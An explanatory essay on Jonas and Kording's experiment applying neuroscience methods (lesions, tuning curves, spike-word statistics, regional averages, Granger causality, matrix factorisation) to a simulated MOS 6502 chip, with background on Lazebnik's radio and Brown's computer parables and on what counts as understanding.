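# Testing neuroscience's methods on a microprocessor, and what it means for interpreting neural networks

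## The chip, the methods and what counts as understanding

Neuroscientists study how a brain produces behaviour largely by damaging parts of it, recording the activity of its cells, or stimulating them. These methods yield plenty of results, but nobody has an independent account of how the brain works to check them against. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) instead studied the MOS 6502, a microprocessor from 1975 that people designed and fully understand. A sound method should recover how such a machine works. They found a good deal of structure in the chip's activity, but their analyses did not produce a satisfying account of how the chip computes.

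Artificial neural networks raise the same problem. A network acquires its computations through training, so no designer has written down how it works. Researchers try to interpret it by disabling its components, recording their activity and driving them, much as neuroscientists do with cells. Jonas and Kording already cited these networks as another engineered system that scientists were struggling to reverse-engineer.

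Failure on a chip does not strictly prove that a method fails on a brain. Neurons are noisy and analogue, a typical neuron has several orders of magnitude more inputs than a transistor, and brains evolved rather than being designed by a small team of engineers. Jonas and Kording concede all this but argue that many of the differences should make the chip easier to study, because it has one type of transistor, is deterministic, and has a few thousand parts, any of which an experimenter can manipulate in simulation. Like a brain, the chip also consists of many simple repeated units organised into specialised modules, with memory and a way of routing information. Anyone who trusts a method on brains after it has failed on the chip should therefore explain which property of brains makes it work there.

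### From a radio to a computer

The idea goes back to a humorous essay by the biologist Lazebnik (2002), *Can a biologist fix a radio?* Lazebnik studied how cells kill themselves. He wrote that his field published about 10,000 papers a year, yet researchers seemed to understand the process less as the papers accumulated. Following a school mathematics teacher's advice to test an approach on a problem with a known solution, he chose a broken transistor radio. It had about a hundred components, roughly as many as there are molecules in a reasonably complex signalling pathway in a cell.

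His imaginary biologists buy a large supply of identical radios, sort the parts by shape and colour, and begin removing them one at a time. Someone finds a wire whose loss stops the music. It leads to a long extendable metal object, which the field names the Most Important Component. Then a graduate student shows that some radios play perfectly well without that object and need a different one, made of graphite. The quarrel lasts until a third researcher finds a switch whose position determines which of the two the radio needs. (Anyone who has owned such a radio will probably recognise two aerials and a waveband switch.)

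The biologists end up with a catalogue of every part, every connection and the effect of every removal. Lazebnik says this would sometimes help them repair the radio. If a component is red in working radios and black in the broken one, replacing it will probably fix the problem. But a radio can also fail because several adjustable components have drifted out of tune, and then the catalogue is no help because every part looks normal and every connection is in place. Lazebnik blames the language biologists use, because their diagrams of boxes and arrows rarely permit a clear prediction. An engineer's circuit diagram follows fixed rules and gives quantities, so any trained reader can calculate with it.

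In *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, Brown (2014) moved the story to a desktop computer and gave the characters the tools of brain research. One character places electrodes all over the motherboard and finds that the disk controller shows higher voltages when the disk is in use. Others build a camera that measures the heat of each component, and map the "networks" that warm up together during different tasks. A neurophysiologist lowers a fine electrode into the processor, finds a spot that responds to certain numbers, and concludes that the area represents numbers. A neuropsychologist objects that these findings don't show that any region is necessary. She collects a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows, picks out those that cannot display video, and finds that they share damage to the video card.

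Most of what these researchers report is true, and some of it is useful. With the heat camera, for example, they can diagnose a broken disk controller. But none of them could say how the computer works, which Brown attributed to the lack of a shared theory of mechanism that both experimenters and modellers can read. *Predictive coding and stochastic resonance as fundamental principles of auditory perception* (Schilling, Sedley and colleagues, 2022) treats the radio, the computer and the microprocessor as a series and draws a different lesson from each: the radio shows the need for a formal language, the computer for a mechanistic theory, and the microprocessor for adequate methods of analysis. The findings in the radio and computer stories were invented, whereas the microprocessor experiment tested the methods on a real design, where they could have succeeded.

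### The MOS 6502

Versions of the 6502 ran the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and the Atari video game console. Its original paper designs are lost, but the manufacturer's manual survives. According to *The MOS 6502 and the Best Layout Guy in the World*, Greg James, Barry Silverman and Brian Silverman recovered the complete wiring from microscope photographs of the bare silicon, which let them simulate the chip transistor by transistor.

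A transistor here is a switch with three terminals, and the voltage at one controls whether current can pass between the other two. The reconstruction contains 3,510 transistors and 1,018 simpler devices called pull-ups. Each pull-up feeds a wire from the power supply, keeping it at a high voltage unless something drains it. The trade magazine EDN (1975) credited this type of pull-up with sharp switching and low power consumption.

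High and low voltages stand for 1 and 0, and small groups of transistors form logic gates, which compute simple functions of these bits. In a NAND gate, two transistors sit one after the other between the output wire and ground, while a pull-up holds the output at 1. When both inputs are 1, both transistors switch on and connect the output to ground, so it falls to 0. Otherwise it stays at 1.

A few gates make a one-bit adder. It takes one bit from each of two numbers and a carry from the column to the right. The sum bit is 1 if an odd number of those three bits are 1, and the adder carries 1 to the left if at least two of them are 1. Eight adders in a row add two bytes. To add 3 (00000011) and 1 (00000001), the rightmost adder gives 0 and carries 1, the next does the same, the third gives 1, and the result is 00000100, or 4.

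MOS Technology's *MCS6500 Microcomputer Family Hardware Manual* (1976) divides the processor into two sections. One of them, the register section, holds and combines numbers. A register is a row of latches, circuits that each store one bit. The 6502 has very few registers: an accumulator for the results of most arithmetic; two index registers and a stack pointer for working out memory addresses; a status register for facts such as whether the last addition produced a carry; and a 16-bit program counter that steps through the addresses of successive instructions. The arithmetic logic unit, which contains the adders, combines the numbers. It cannot keep a result for more than one cycle, so every result must go straight to a register or to memory.

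The control section determines which of these movements happen, and when. An instruction reaches the chip as a pattern of eight bits and is stored in the instruction register. The instruction decoder, a block of gates, activates particular control lines based on that pattern and the number of cycles since the instruction began. One line might connect the accumulator to the arithmetic unit, and another might load the result back.

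A clock with two alternating pulses synchronizes all this. During the first pulse, the processor changes the address on its sixteen address wires, and during the second, a byte travels over the eight data wires. At the standard speed of the time, the pair of pulses repeats a million times a second.

Suppose that the accumulator holds 3, the carry is 0, and the next two bytes in memory are 01101001, the code for "add the number that follows", and 00000001. In the first cycle, the processor fetches the instruction: it puts out the address in its program counter, memory returns 01101001, and that byte enters the instruction register. The counter advances, and the second cycle brings in the 1. The decoder's control lines then route the 3 and the 1 to the arithmetic unit, and on the following cycle their sum, 4, goes into the accumulator. By then the next instruction is already on the chip. The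 appendix to MOS Technology's manual (1976), which lists the traffic on the wires cycle by cycle, shows that the processor executes an instruction of this type while fetching and decoding the next one. The processor only repeats these three steps, fetching, decoding and executing, whether the program is a sum or a video game.

### Lesion, recording and stimulation

A lesion disables a part so that the experimenter can see what fails. Jonas and Kording did this by forcing one transistor permanently on, so that it still conducted but could no longer switch in response to its input. If a behaviour disappears, the part was necessary for that behaviour under the conditions of the test. The result depends on those conditions. Each aerial in Lazebnik's radio is necessary at one position of the switch and dispensable at the other, and a system with two copies of a part may lose either one without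 a symptom. Showing that a part is necessary also doesn't show what it does. Cutting the 6502's power supply stops all arithmetic, although the power pin does no arithmetic itself.

Recording measures the activity of parts while the system runs, without changing it. On its own, it supports claims of correlation. A wire that goes high whenever the program adds might carry the sum, the command to add, or some consequence of the addition, and the trace could look the same in each case. Telling these possibilities apart is even harder on the 6502 because its instructions overlap. While the arithmetic unit works on one instruction, the data wires carry the code of the next, so two simultaneous signals may belong to different operations.

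In stimulation, the experimenter drives a part from outside and watches for changes downstream or in behaviour. A change shows that the part can cause that effect. For example, the 6502's read/write line drops to a low voltage only when the processor is about to store a byte. If an experimenter forces it low at another time, memory will store whatever is on the data wires. This shows that the line can cause a write, but not when it does so in normal operation or what normally controls it. Strong enough stimulation may also produce effects that never occur in the undisturbed system.

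Each method has different gaps, so researchers combine them. Convergent evidence is support for one claim from several methods that could each have contradicted it. For example, if a certain control line loads the accumulator, the line should be active whenever a result arrives there, disabling it should leave the old number in place, and driving it at the wrong time should make the accumulator load then. These results support the claim only because each test could have gone the other way.

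Scholars also use the word more loosely, for several lines of work that together suggest a new theory. *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology* traces one theory of the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes, to a convergence of awkward lesion findings, rodent experiments, mathematics and modelling. That explains where the theory came from, but researchers still have to test it in ways that it could fail.

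Even the strict kind of convergence can leave a mechanism unexplained. In Brown's tale, the heat-camera researchers find that the disk and its controller become active together. Someone then traces the ribbon cable between the two, and the anatomy matches the correlations. Both methods correctly indicate that the controller and the disk are connected and work together, but neither explains how the controller finds a file.

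### What would count as understanding

Jonas and Kording name several standards for judging such results. One is Lazebnik's, that you understand a system when you can fix a broken one. This test is practical but rather uneven, since a technician can replace a scorched component without knowing what it did, but needs real knowledge to fix a radio that is merely out of tune.

A stricter standard is that a researcher understands a part of the brain when they can describe its inputs, its outputs and the transformation between them accurately enough for a synthetic device to replace it. Some neuroengineers are pursuing this for sensory and memory systems. However, a replacement only has to give the same outputs as the original for the same inputs. A table of 65,536 stored sums could replace a circuit that adds two bytes, and its builder would not need to know that the circuit works by carrying.

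The vision scientist David Marr made the distinction that the table blurs explicit by separating three levels of analysis, a scheme Jonas and Kording credit to him and Tomaso Poggio. The computational level concerns the problem the system solves, which here is finding the sum of two numbers. The algorithmic level concerns the procedure and the representations it works on, here binary digits added column by column with a carry. The implementation level concerns how physical parts carry out the procedure, which on the 6502 means transistors, pull-ups and the wires between them. An answer at one level does not settle the others. The table of sums solves the same problem by another procedure, and a schoolchild can follow the chip's procedure with a pencil instead of transistors.

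Jonas and Kording wanted to understand the chip at all of these levels, but they specifically asked how small circuit elements, such as registers and adders, give rise to a machine that can run any program. Most computer science undergraduates learn the answer, so the methods' results are fairly easy to score. A good result would point towards the cycle of fetching, decoding and executing instructions, and towards the modules that carry it out. It could leave out most individual transistors, much as an account of the hippocampus can leave out most individual neurons.

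Philosophers who write about mechanism ask for something similar. *Pseudo‐mechanistic Explanations in Psychology and Cognitive Neuroscience* uses the example of a car. Explaining its capacity to move requires the engine, the transmission and the wheels, and also an idea of how they interact. *A Critical Perspective on Neural Mechanisms in Cognitive Neuroscience* (van Bree, 2023) combines this view with Marr's levels. The computation is what needs explaining, and the mechanism that explains it is an algorithm together with the parts that realise it. Van Bree distinguishes a "premechanism" stage of research, which narrows down where and when a computation takes place, from the stage that shows how organised interactions between parts produce it. By this distinction, a list of every transistor that a program needs, or of every wire that is active during an addition, belongs to the premechanism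 stage, even if it is complete.

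## The experiment on the chip: wiring diagram and lesions

To try these methods on the 6502, Jonas and Kording needed a copy of the chip that they could observe and damage freely. They took one from Visual6502, the project that James and the two Silvermans set up to preserve old chips.

### From photographs to a running chip

The Visual6502 team dissolved the chip's casing with hot sulfuric acid to expose the silicon. They photographed the surface in 72 shots and combined them into an image of 342 million pixels, according to slides that James, Silverman and Silverman (2010) showed at a computer graphics conference. The team then stripped the chip down to its lowest layer, photographed that too, and aligned the two images. *Visualizing a Classic CPU in Action* (James, Silverman and Silverman, 2010) describes how they traced each wire and contact as a polygon, layer by layer. A program then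 applied geometric rules to the whole drawing to identify the components. For example, there is a transistor wherever a certain kind of wire crosses a conducting strip of silicon. The program's output was the netlist, the complete record of which part connects to which.

Jonas and Kording partly credit computer vision for this tracing and compare the process with how neuroscientists now reconstruct neurons. The project's own *F.A.Q* describes more manual work. The team spent about two months on automatic tracing but gave it up because cleaning up the results took longer than drawing the polygons by hand. James drew the 6502 in about a month of spare time. The team found eight errors among more than 20,000 components and corrected them along the way. The layer that would have shown the pull-ups was missing from the photographs, so the team inferred them from the pattern of the surrounding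 wiring. It identified the transistors directly from the images.

The simulation ignores resistance and delay, treating every transistor as a perfect switch. If a wire briefly connects to both the power supply and ground, the simulation treats it as grounded. These simplifications seem to leave the logic intact. In *Sim2600*, the Atari console simulator, James (2014) reports that a programmable chip implementing the same model runs well in the original sockets of Atari and Commodore machines.

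The copy can therefore replace the original, yet James and colleagues stress in their slides that they built it "without having to know a thing about CPU instructions". Nobody could yet copy a brain this way, even with its complete wiring, because researchers don't know the input-output behaviour of each neuron and synapse as they do for a transistor.

### Three games and no player

Jonas and Kording used video games for the Atari console as the processor's behaviours. Their simulation also models the console's video chip transistor by transistor, but uses ordinary software for the memory and the game cartridge. They wrote a faster version of the simulator, which ran about 1,000 clock cycles a second. At that speed, simulating one second of activity on a chip that runs at a million cycles a second takes about 17 minutes.

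Jonas and Kording ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall for ten seconds of behaviour each and obtained more than 250 frames per game. They left out the fourth available game, Asteroids, because it did not reliably produce a picture. James explains that Asteroids waits for someone to press the console's Reset switch, and the simulator had no switches. It had no joystick either, so "playing Donkey Kong" in this study means that the program started up and drew frames without any player input. Jonas and Kording themselves describe what they simulated as booting.

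Games are messy behaviours for an experiment because the processor constantly fetches, adds, compares and stores in all of them. Jonas and Kording could have written short programs that each exercised one operation. They kept to games because neuroscientists cannot run custom code on an animal, and even the simplest laboratory task combines attention, perception and movement. This choice makes the comparison with neuroscience fairer, but it gives up one of the chip's main advantages and weakens the lesion study.

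### Sorting transistors by their wiring

A full netlist lets us test how much the wiring alone reveals about function. Jonas and Kording had already built a tool for this, based on a stochastic block model. The model assumes that each member of a network belongs to a hidden type, and that the chance of a connection between any two members depends only on their types. It then looks for the types that make the observed connections most probable. For example, given a list of who telephones whom in a large company, it could sort the staff into groups without their names or job titles, because people who do the same job probably call the same sorts of people.

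The version that Jonas and Kording (2015) presented in *Automatic discovery of cell types and microcircuitry from neural connectomics* also takes distance into account. This matters because a plain block model tends to mistake a neighbourhood for a type: cells that connect only to nearby cells fall into many small local cliques, even if they are all of one kind. In the version for the chip, the probability that two transistors a distance d apart connect is

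p(d) = p_min + (p_max − p_min) / (1 + e^((d − μ)/λ))

The probability is close to p_max when d is much smaller than μ, and falls to a low background rate, p_min, when d is much larger. The parameter λ sets how sharply it falls. Each pair of types has its own μ and p_max, so one type might connect only to close neighbours while another connects across the whole region. The program starts from random groupings and repeatedly reassigns members, favouring groupings that make the real wiring more probable. It also chooses the number of types, and is built to favour adding members to groups that are already large.

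The tool had some success on real nervous tissue. Jonas and Kording ran it on 950 cells from a mouse retina, which anatomists had already classified. Its groups largely matched the broad classes, although it merged many of the 71 finer types. It also roughly separated the motor neurons, sensory neurons and interneurons of the worm *C. elegans*.

For the 6502, the researchers gave the algorithm only part of the chip, a region they had picked by eye because it contains the index registers X and Y and the stack pointer, S. The photographs did not show which of a transistor's two current-carrying terminals was the source and which was the drain, so the researchers supplied six separate tables of connections, one for each ordered pair of a transistor's three terminals.

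The program sorted the transistors into five types. One type contains clocked transistors, which help to hold a stored bit from one cycle to the next. Transistors in two other types have one terminal connected to ground, and most of them work as inverters, which turn a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1. The fourth type controls whether the registers read from or write to a shared set of data wires, and the fifth controls the arithmetic unit. On a map of the chip, the types form neat rows and columns that follow the designers' layout.

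In 2015 Jonas and Kording presented this result as a success, since a computer architect would recognise the groups. Two years later they called it "superficially impressive" and said it came nowhere near explaining the processor. These verdicts can both be right, because the groups reflect real differences in how the designers used transistors, but the chip has only one physical type of transistor. The groups are roles that identical parts take on because of their position in a circuit. In a brain, where cells also differ in shape and chemistry, a researcher who found such groups might well report five kinds of cell and start looking for the genes that distinguish them.

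The result also depended heavily on prior knowledge. Jonas and Kording chose a region whose function they knew, and they identified the roles by comparing the groups with the chip's schematics. The program produced only unlabelled clusters and the connection probabilities between them. Someone without the schematics would see that certain transistors resemble one another, but would still have to discover that they store bits, that eight of these stores make a register, and that programs use one of these registers to keep track of a stack in memory.

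### Breaking one transistor at a time

Unlike the wiring analysis, the lesion study covered the whole chip. The procedure was the same for each of the 3,510 transistors:

1. Force the transistor on by holding its input high.
2. Start one of the games.
3. Check whether the system gets far enough to draw the first frame. If it does not, count the lesion as a loss of function for that game.
4. Repeat with the other two games.

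This comes to 10,530 combinations of transistor and game. Jonas and Kording report that a lesion stopped all three games for 1,560 transistors, two games for 200, only one for 186 and none for 1,565. These figures add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors, so one of the counts must be slightly off, though not by enough to matter for the argument.

Lesions should be easier to interpret in the chip than in a brain, for two reasons. About 55 per cent of the chip's transistors were necessary for at least one game, whereas most animals can lose a single neuron without any obvious effect. (Jonas and Kording mention exceptions in simple animals, such as H1, a motion-sensitive cell in the fly.) Unlike a brain, the chip also cannot reorganise itself after an injury.

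Removing any one of 186 transistors stopped only one game from starting. Space Invaders and Pitfall might start normally without a certain transistor, for example, while Donkey Kong does not. Jonas and Kording call it "grossly misleading" to conclude that this is a Donkey Kong transistor, because transistors implement simple functions that any program can use.

The NAND gate described earlier, whose output should be 0 only when both inputs are 1, shows how the illusion can arise. If the first of its two transistors is forced on, the gate still works when the first input is 1, because that transistor would have been on anyway. It also works when both inputs are 0, because the second transistor still blocks the path to ground. It fails only when the first input is 0 and the second is 1, giving 0 instead of 1. If Donkey Kong produces that combination at some critical moment while starting up,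 and the other two games never do, the lesion stops only Donkey Kong, even though the gate has no more to do with Donkey Kong than with any other program that needs that combination.

The label also depends on which other games the experimenters tried, but a finding about how a transistor works should not. If Donkey Kong were the only game, every transistor it needs would count as a Donkey Kong transistor. Adding games can only shorten that list, because each new game may need some of the same transistors. If Asteroids had run, some of the 186 might have moved into another category.

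In their 2016 preprint, Jonas and Kording wrote that one might conclude these transistors were "uniquely responsible" for a game. The published version has "uniquely necessary", which is closer to what a lesion can establish. Strictly, the result is that each of these transistors must be able to switch off for one game to draw its first frame, but not for two other games to draw theirs.

Even that concerns a very short stretch of the program. James notes that the first visible pixels often appear only after 10,000 half-cycles of the clock (about five milliseconds at a million cycles a second), once the program has cleared part of its memory and sent the television a few synchronizing signals. Much of what the lesions tested was therefore this preparation, which has little to do with how the games differ.

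The 1,565 lesions without effect are no easier to interpret. A lesion would pass the test as long as a frame appeared, even if the picture was garbled or the game crashed on the second frame. Some circuits may also have been unused. The Atari's version of the chip, for example, holds its two interrupt inputs permanently high, so outside devices can never use them to interrupt a running program. Transistors that serve only this purpose could seem unnecessary here but be essential in another computer. The 1,560 lesions that stopped everything presumably include very different faults, in the clock circuits, the decoder or the program counter, but the test gives all of them the same result.

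A more informative measure would have helped, because three yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most eight patterns of failure, far too few to separate the functions of a processor. Jonas and Kording put more weight on the choice of behaviour. They argue that if the chip had repeated one mathematical operation at every step, the lesions could have shown which parts that operation needs. They also accept that larger lesions, such as removing the whole video chip, might reveal a rough division of labour, but they do not think knowing where a function is located amounts to understanding how it works.

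### Stimulation and combined tests

The term "lesion" fits these interventions only loosely. Destroying a neuron silences it, whereas Jonas and Kording held each transistor in its active state. The nearest equivalent in neuroscience would be stimulating a cell constantly with an electrode. The experiment was in this sense a crude stimulation study, although they recorded only what stopped working. Forcing the transistors off instead would have caused different faults.

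They did not run a separate stimulation experiment with brief pulses at chosen moments. A commentary from Stanford, *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, points to this gap and describes work in which researchers stimulated small, functionally defined groups of neurons and mapped the activity that followed. According to the commentary, doing the same to a single transistor would quickly show how it works. On the simulated chip, that experiment would be unnecessary because the simulator already contains the rule for a transistor. Stimulation would have been more useful one level up, for instance to find which registers change when a given control line goes high.

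The study also never uses a result from one method to test a claim from another. It reports the wiring types, the lesion counts and several analyses of recorded activity separately, though the data would have allowed such a test. If the wiring analysis is right that certain transistors connect a register to the shared data wires, then forcing one of them on should let the register's contents mix with whatever else is on those wires. Checking whether a first frame appears is too coarse to detect this, but the simulator gives the voltage on every wire, so a recording made during the lesion could have confirmed or refuted the claim.

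## The experiment on the chip: recordings and their statistics

Jonas and Kording made long recordings of the chip, all while it was intact. Their simulator gives the state of every transistor at every step, roughly 1.5 gigabytes a second. This record is far more complete than any recording of a brain. They applied standard neural data analyses to it, starting with single transistors and ending with the whole chip.

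Anyone can compare the results with the standard block diagram of the 6502, which shows its registers, control lines and buses, the shared wires that carry numbers between registers. According to NESdev Wiki's *Visual6502wiki/Hanson's Block Diagram*, Donald Hanson based the diagram on work he did in 1982 from a blueprint of the chip, so it is independent of recordings of the chip's activity.

Many of the methods are designed for spikes, the brief electrical pulses that neurons send one another. Jonas and Kording counted a spike whenever a transistor switched from off to on. They used switching rather than the voltages on the wires because they thought it was closer to the signal neuroscientists can readily record. They plotted the switching of ten transistors, chosen because their rates varied enough, and the plot looked very much like the activity of ten neurons.

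This conversion loses information about how long a transistor stays on. A transistor produces one spike whether it stays on for a thousand timesteps or just one. That is awkward in a machine that stores numbers, because a transistor kept on by a stored 1 produces no further spikes. Jonas and Kording accept that the conversion may create artefacts, but point out that spikes also only approximate what a neuron's activity does.

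### Transistors tuned to brightness

A tuning curve plots a unit's average activity against the value of some stimulus or output. For the chip, Jonas and Kording chose the brightness of the most recently displayed pixel. They counted each transistor's spikes over the preceding 100 timesteps and averaged the counts for each brightness. The games use only a few colours, so brightness takes only a few values. Jonas and Kording used Space Invaders because its brightness values occurred most evenly. They measured how well a bell-shaped curve fitted each result, and sorted the curves by eye into simple and complex.

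A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness. Some had a single preferred brightness, and others responded more irregularly. A researcher who found the same tuning in neurons might have reported finding brightness detectors and then mapped where they were.

The five transistors that Jonas and Kording show have no direct connection with the brightness of the pixel. The Atari's video chip produces the picture, and the processor only sends it bytes. Jonas and Kording think the tuning probably reflects differences between stages of the game. Suppose a program adds up scores and positions while the screen is black. Every busy transistor in the adder would then appear tuned to black, and would lose that tuning if the programmer changed the background to blue. The 100-timestep window makes such confusions more likely, because the processor can execute several instructions in that time and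 the count combines them.

This problem is less severe in many experiments on the senses. A researcher who shows an animal bright and dark patches in random order breaks the link between brightness and whatever else the animal is doing. Jonas and Kording could not do this because brightness was an output of their system, and each game determined its order. Their result therefore bears more directly on studies that relate neurons to movements, choices or natural behaviour than on studies that use randomised stimuli. Even with random stimuli, tuning does not show what part a neuron plays in the computation.

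A better choice of variable would have helped. In slides about the study, *What kinds of algorithms would it take for a neuroscientist to understand a microprocessor?*, Kording (2016) suggests running many programs and relating the activity to the instructions. For instance, the chip has a control line that loads the X register from a bus. This line should be active during instructions that put a new value into X and usually inactive otherwise, so a plot of its activity against the instructions would come close to describing its function. But to make that plot, a researcher must already know that the machine executes instructions and be able to tell which one it is executing at each moment.

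### Spike words

The next analysis looks at groups of transistors. A spike word is the pattern of active and inactive units in one short interval, written as a row of ones and zeros. Jonas and Kording took the first 100 milliseconds of Space Invaders and randomly picked 64 transistors from those with firing rates close to the chip's average. Most pairs were very weakly correlated, so it would seem reasonable to treat the transistors as independent.

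To test this, Jonas and Kording counted how many of the 64 transistors spiked in each word, and shuffled the data in a way that would have left the distribution of these counts unchanged if the transistors were independent. The distribution changed a great deal, and they wrote that the assumption of independence "fails disastrously" for large groups.

The two findings are compatible because 64 transistors form 2,016 pairs, and many tiny correlations add up. If each of N units is active with probability p, and every pair has the same correlation ρ, the variance of the number active at once is

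Var(K) = N p (1 − p) [1 + (N − 1) ρ]

Take 64 units that are each active a tenth of the time. If they are independent, the number active has a mean of 6.4 and a standard deviation of 2.4. A correlation of only 0.05 between every pair, which would be hard to detect in a short recording, raises the standard deviation to 4.9. Words with very many or very few spikes then become much more common. (These are made-up numbers, not measurements from the chip.)

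Jonas and Kording took the analysis from a 2006 paper by Schneidman and colleagues, who found the same combination of weak correlations between pairs and strong correlations across groups in a population of neurons. Neuroscientists often hope such statistics will reveal how neurons interact, but the processor produces very similar statistics from very simple interactions.

The clock is a likely cause. According to *6502 Integration*, a description of the chip's circuits, the signals for the two clock phases have to reach every part of the chip. NESdev Wiki's *Visual6502wiki/6502 datapath* adds that the control lines for the registers and the arithmetic unit take their new values during the second phase, and that most take effect in the next first phase. During every second phase, the chip also drives all its internal buses high, ready for the next transfer. Large numbers of transistors can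 therefore switch only at the same few moments, even when they are involved in unrelated operations. A researcher who found this pattern in the spike words would learn that the transistors share a common timing, but not what the chip does in each clock phase.

Weak correlations between pairs can also hide an exact relationship. The one-bit adder described earlier gives a sum of 1 when an odd number of its three inputs are 1. If the inputs are random, the sum is uncorrelated with each of them, and knowing two of them does not help to predict it, but all three together determine it completely. A researcher who analysed only pairs would see four unrelated wires and miss the relationship needed to recognise an adder.

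### Regional averages and rhythms

Neuroscientists often cannot record single cells, so they measure the combined activity of many. An electrode in the brain picks up a local field potential, a slowly varying voltage from thousands of nearby cells, and functional MRI measures changes in blood oxygen over a small volume. Jonas and Kording imitated these signals by adding up the switching around chosen points on the chip. They gave nearby transistors more weight, using a bell-shaped curve with a standard deviation of half a millimetre, then smoothed the totals over four timesteps.

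The traces from Donkey Kong look quite like brain signals. To find their rhythms, Jonas and Kording cut each trace into stretches of 256 samples, measured how much of the variation occurred at each frequency (the power), and averaged over the stretches. Different regions had different rhythms. Overall, power fell with frequency roughly as the power law 1/f^α, where α is a constant. This relationship appears as a straight line when both axes are logarithmic.

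Both results have well-known interpretations in neuroscience. Researchers have proposed that a region's rhythms offer a clue to its local computation and to how regions communicate. Many also see a power law as a sign of self-organised criticality, in which a system keeps itself at the boundary between activity that dies away and activity that spreads without limit. A neuroscientist could have concluded from these traces that the chip's regions communicate at their own frequencies and that the whole system operates near a critical point.

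Jonas and Kording describe the particular frequencies of the 6502's rhythms, and their locations on the chip, as by-products of the computation that reveal little about how information flows. A rhythm can change even when the program still computes the same thing. masswerk's *6502 Instruction Set* notes that some instructions take an extra clock cycle when the address they compute crosses a boundary between 256-byte blocks of memory. If a programmer moves a table by a few bytes so that it straddles such a boundary, a loop that reads the table takes slightly longer to run, which changes the rhythm.

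The power law is also weaker evidence than it seems. Stretches of 256 samples can only resolve frequencies between one cycle per 256 samples and one per two samples, a 128-fold range, and many different curves look roughly straight over so short a range. Part of the decline must also come from smoothing over four timesteps, which suppresses the highest frequencies. Jonas and Kording had expected much sharper peaks from a machine that runs on a clock, and they concluded that many simple identical elements can together produce a broad mixture of frequencies. Neuroscientists often treat such a mixture as a clue to the biophysics of the cells, but the chip has only one kind of transistor.

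Averaging over a region also makes it impossible to recover the number a register holds, however long the recording. A register that holds 1 and a register that holds 128 each have exactly one bit set, in different positions, so a sum over the region gives nearly the same total for both.

### Granger causality between five regions

Granger causality is a test of whether one signal helps to predict another. It is popular with neuroscientists who want to know which region influences which but cannot intervene. Suppose that y is the activity of one region and x that of another. The researcher first predicts y from its own past:

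y(t) = a₁ y(t − 1) + … + aₘ y(t − m) + e(t)

Then they fit a second model that also includes the past of x:

y(t) = a′₁ y(t − 1) + … + a′ₘ y(t − m) + b₁ x(t − 1) + … + bₘ x(t − m) + e′(t)

A common measure of the influence from x to y is ln[Var(e) / Var(e′)], which is zero if x adds nothing and grows as x improves the prediction. In the conditional version, which Jonas and Kording used, both models also include the past of the other recorded regions. If another recorded region drives both x and y, the first model already includes its past, so the measure should attribute less of that region's influence to x.

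The five regions were two parts of the instruction decoder, the status bits, the registers and the accumulator. For each game, Jonas and Kording used 100 one-millisecond pieces of the averaged signals. They tried values of m from 1 to 31 and chose 20, beyond which a standard score that balances accuracy against the number of parameters improved little.

Some of the resulting arrows were right. One ran from the decoder to the status bits and another from the registers to the accumulator, and Jonas and Kording confirm both links. A third ran from the decoder to the registers, which the decoder does influence through its control lines. These arrows would give a neuroscientist a rough but partly correct picture, in which the decoder comes first and the accumulator receives data from the other registers.

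Other results were wrong. In Donkey Kong, the analysis indicated communication between the two parts of the decoder, although they work independently. This is probably because both parts receive input from the instruction register and the cycle count, which were not among the five regions. If one part tends to respond to these inputs slightly earlier than the other, its past will help to predict the other's future. Conditioning on the remaining regions cannot remove the influence of the shared inputs, because those inputs were not recorded.

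In Pitfall, the analysis gave no arrow from the accumulator to the registers. On the chip, the instructions TAX and TAY copy the accumulator into X and Y, according to masswerk, and the same bus carries numbers in both directions. Pitfall may have used this route very little during the short recording. Granger causality concerns only the influences that affected the signals while the program ran, not every influence the wiring allows. The result may therefore be correct, but a missing arrow is not evidence of a missing connection. To find out what happened in Pitfall, someone would have to change the accumulator during the game and see whether the registers changed too.

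Jonas and Kording also discuss too few arrows to score the method properly. Five regions allow 20 directed links, or 60 over three games, and a full assessment would have to check every link, whether the method drew it or left it out. Wang and Kording (2022) later scored a simpler pairwise version on individual transistors in *Learning domain-specific causal discovery from time series*, and that version's average precision in Donkey Kong was only 0.13 out of 1.

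In the slides, Kording considers how to make each method work on the chip, and answers "No idea!" for spike-word correlations, regional averages and Granger causality.

### Six components for the whole chip

The last analysis used all 3,510 transistors at once. Jonas and Kording first plotted their activity over a million timesteps of each game. Some transistors were more active than others, and the overall activity had a periodic pattern that differed between games. It is hard to learn much more from a plot with thousands of rows, so neuroscientists with recordings of this size usually use dimensionality reduction, which summarises the activity of many units by a few time-varying components.

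Jonas and Kording used non-negative matrix factorisation on the first 100,000 timesteps of each game. Let X be a table of the recorded activity, with one row for each transistor and one column for each timestep. The method looks for two smaller tables, W and H, that contain no negative numbers and minimise the squared error

‖X − WH‖² = Σᵢⱼ (Xᵢⱼ − Σₖ Wᵢₖ Hₖⱼ)²

where k runs over the components. W gives the strength with which each transistor takes part in each component, and H gives the strength of each component at each timestep. With six components, W and H have about 621,000 entries between them, compared with 351 million in X. The method can only reproduce the recording well if many transistors behave alike.

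Because no entry is negative, components can add to one another but never cancel, which often makes them easier to interpret as parts of a whole. If half the transistors are on during the first clock phase and the rest during the second, a separate component can describe each group. A method that allowed negative values could describe how both groups vary around their average activity with a single component that alternates between positive and negative.

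To interpret the six components, Jonas and Kording correlated each with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. In Space Invaders, one component closely followed CLK0, the clock signal that enters the processor. Another followed CLK1OUT, a clock output half a cycle out of step with CLK0, and a third followed the read/write line. Here the method recovered real variables. A neuroscientist with the same result might correctly conclude that the population encodes the clock and the direction of memory traffic.

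Jonas and Kording's way of selecting these matches would be risky on a system without a known answer. Six components and 25 signals give 150 correlations, from which they say they show "particularly interpretable results". If none of the relationships were real and each had a 5 per cent chance of passing a significance test, 7 or 8 would pass on average. If the tests were also independent, at least one would almost certainly pass. A researcher who published only the best three could present chance correlations as a discovery.

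More data would not solve this. Chance correlations would be tiny in 100,000 independent observations, but successive states of a processor are far from independent, because programs run in loops and nearly everything on the chip follows the same clock. Two signals can therefore be strongly correlated even when their functions are unrelated. The 25 signals also overlap. CLK0 and CLK1OUT are almost mirror images, so matching both is closer to one finding than to two.

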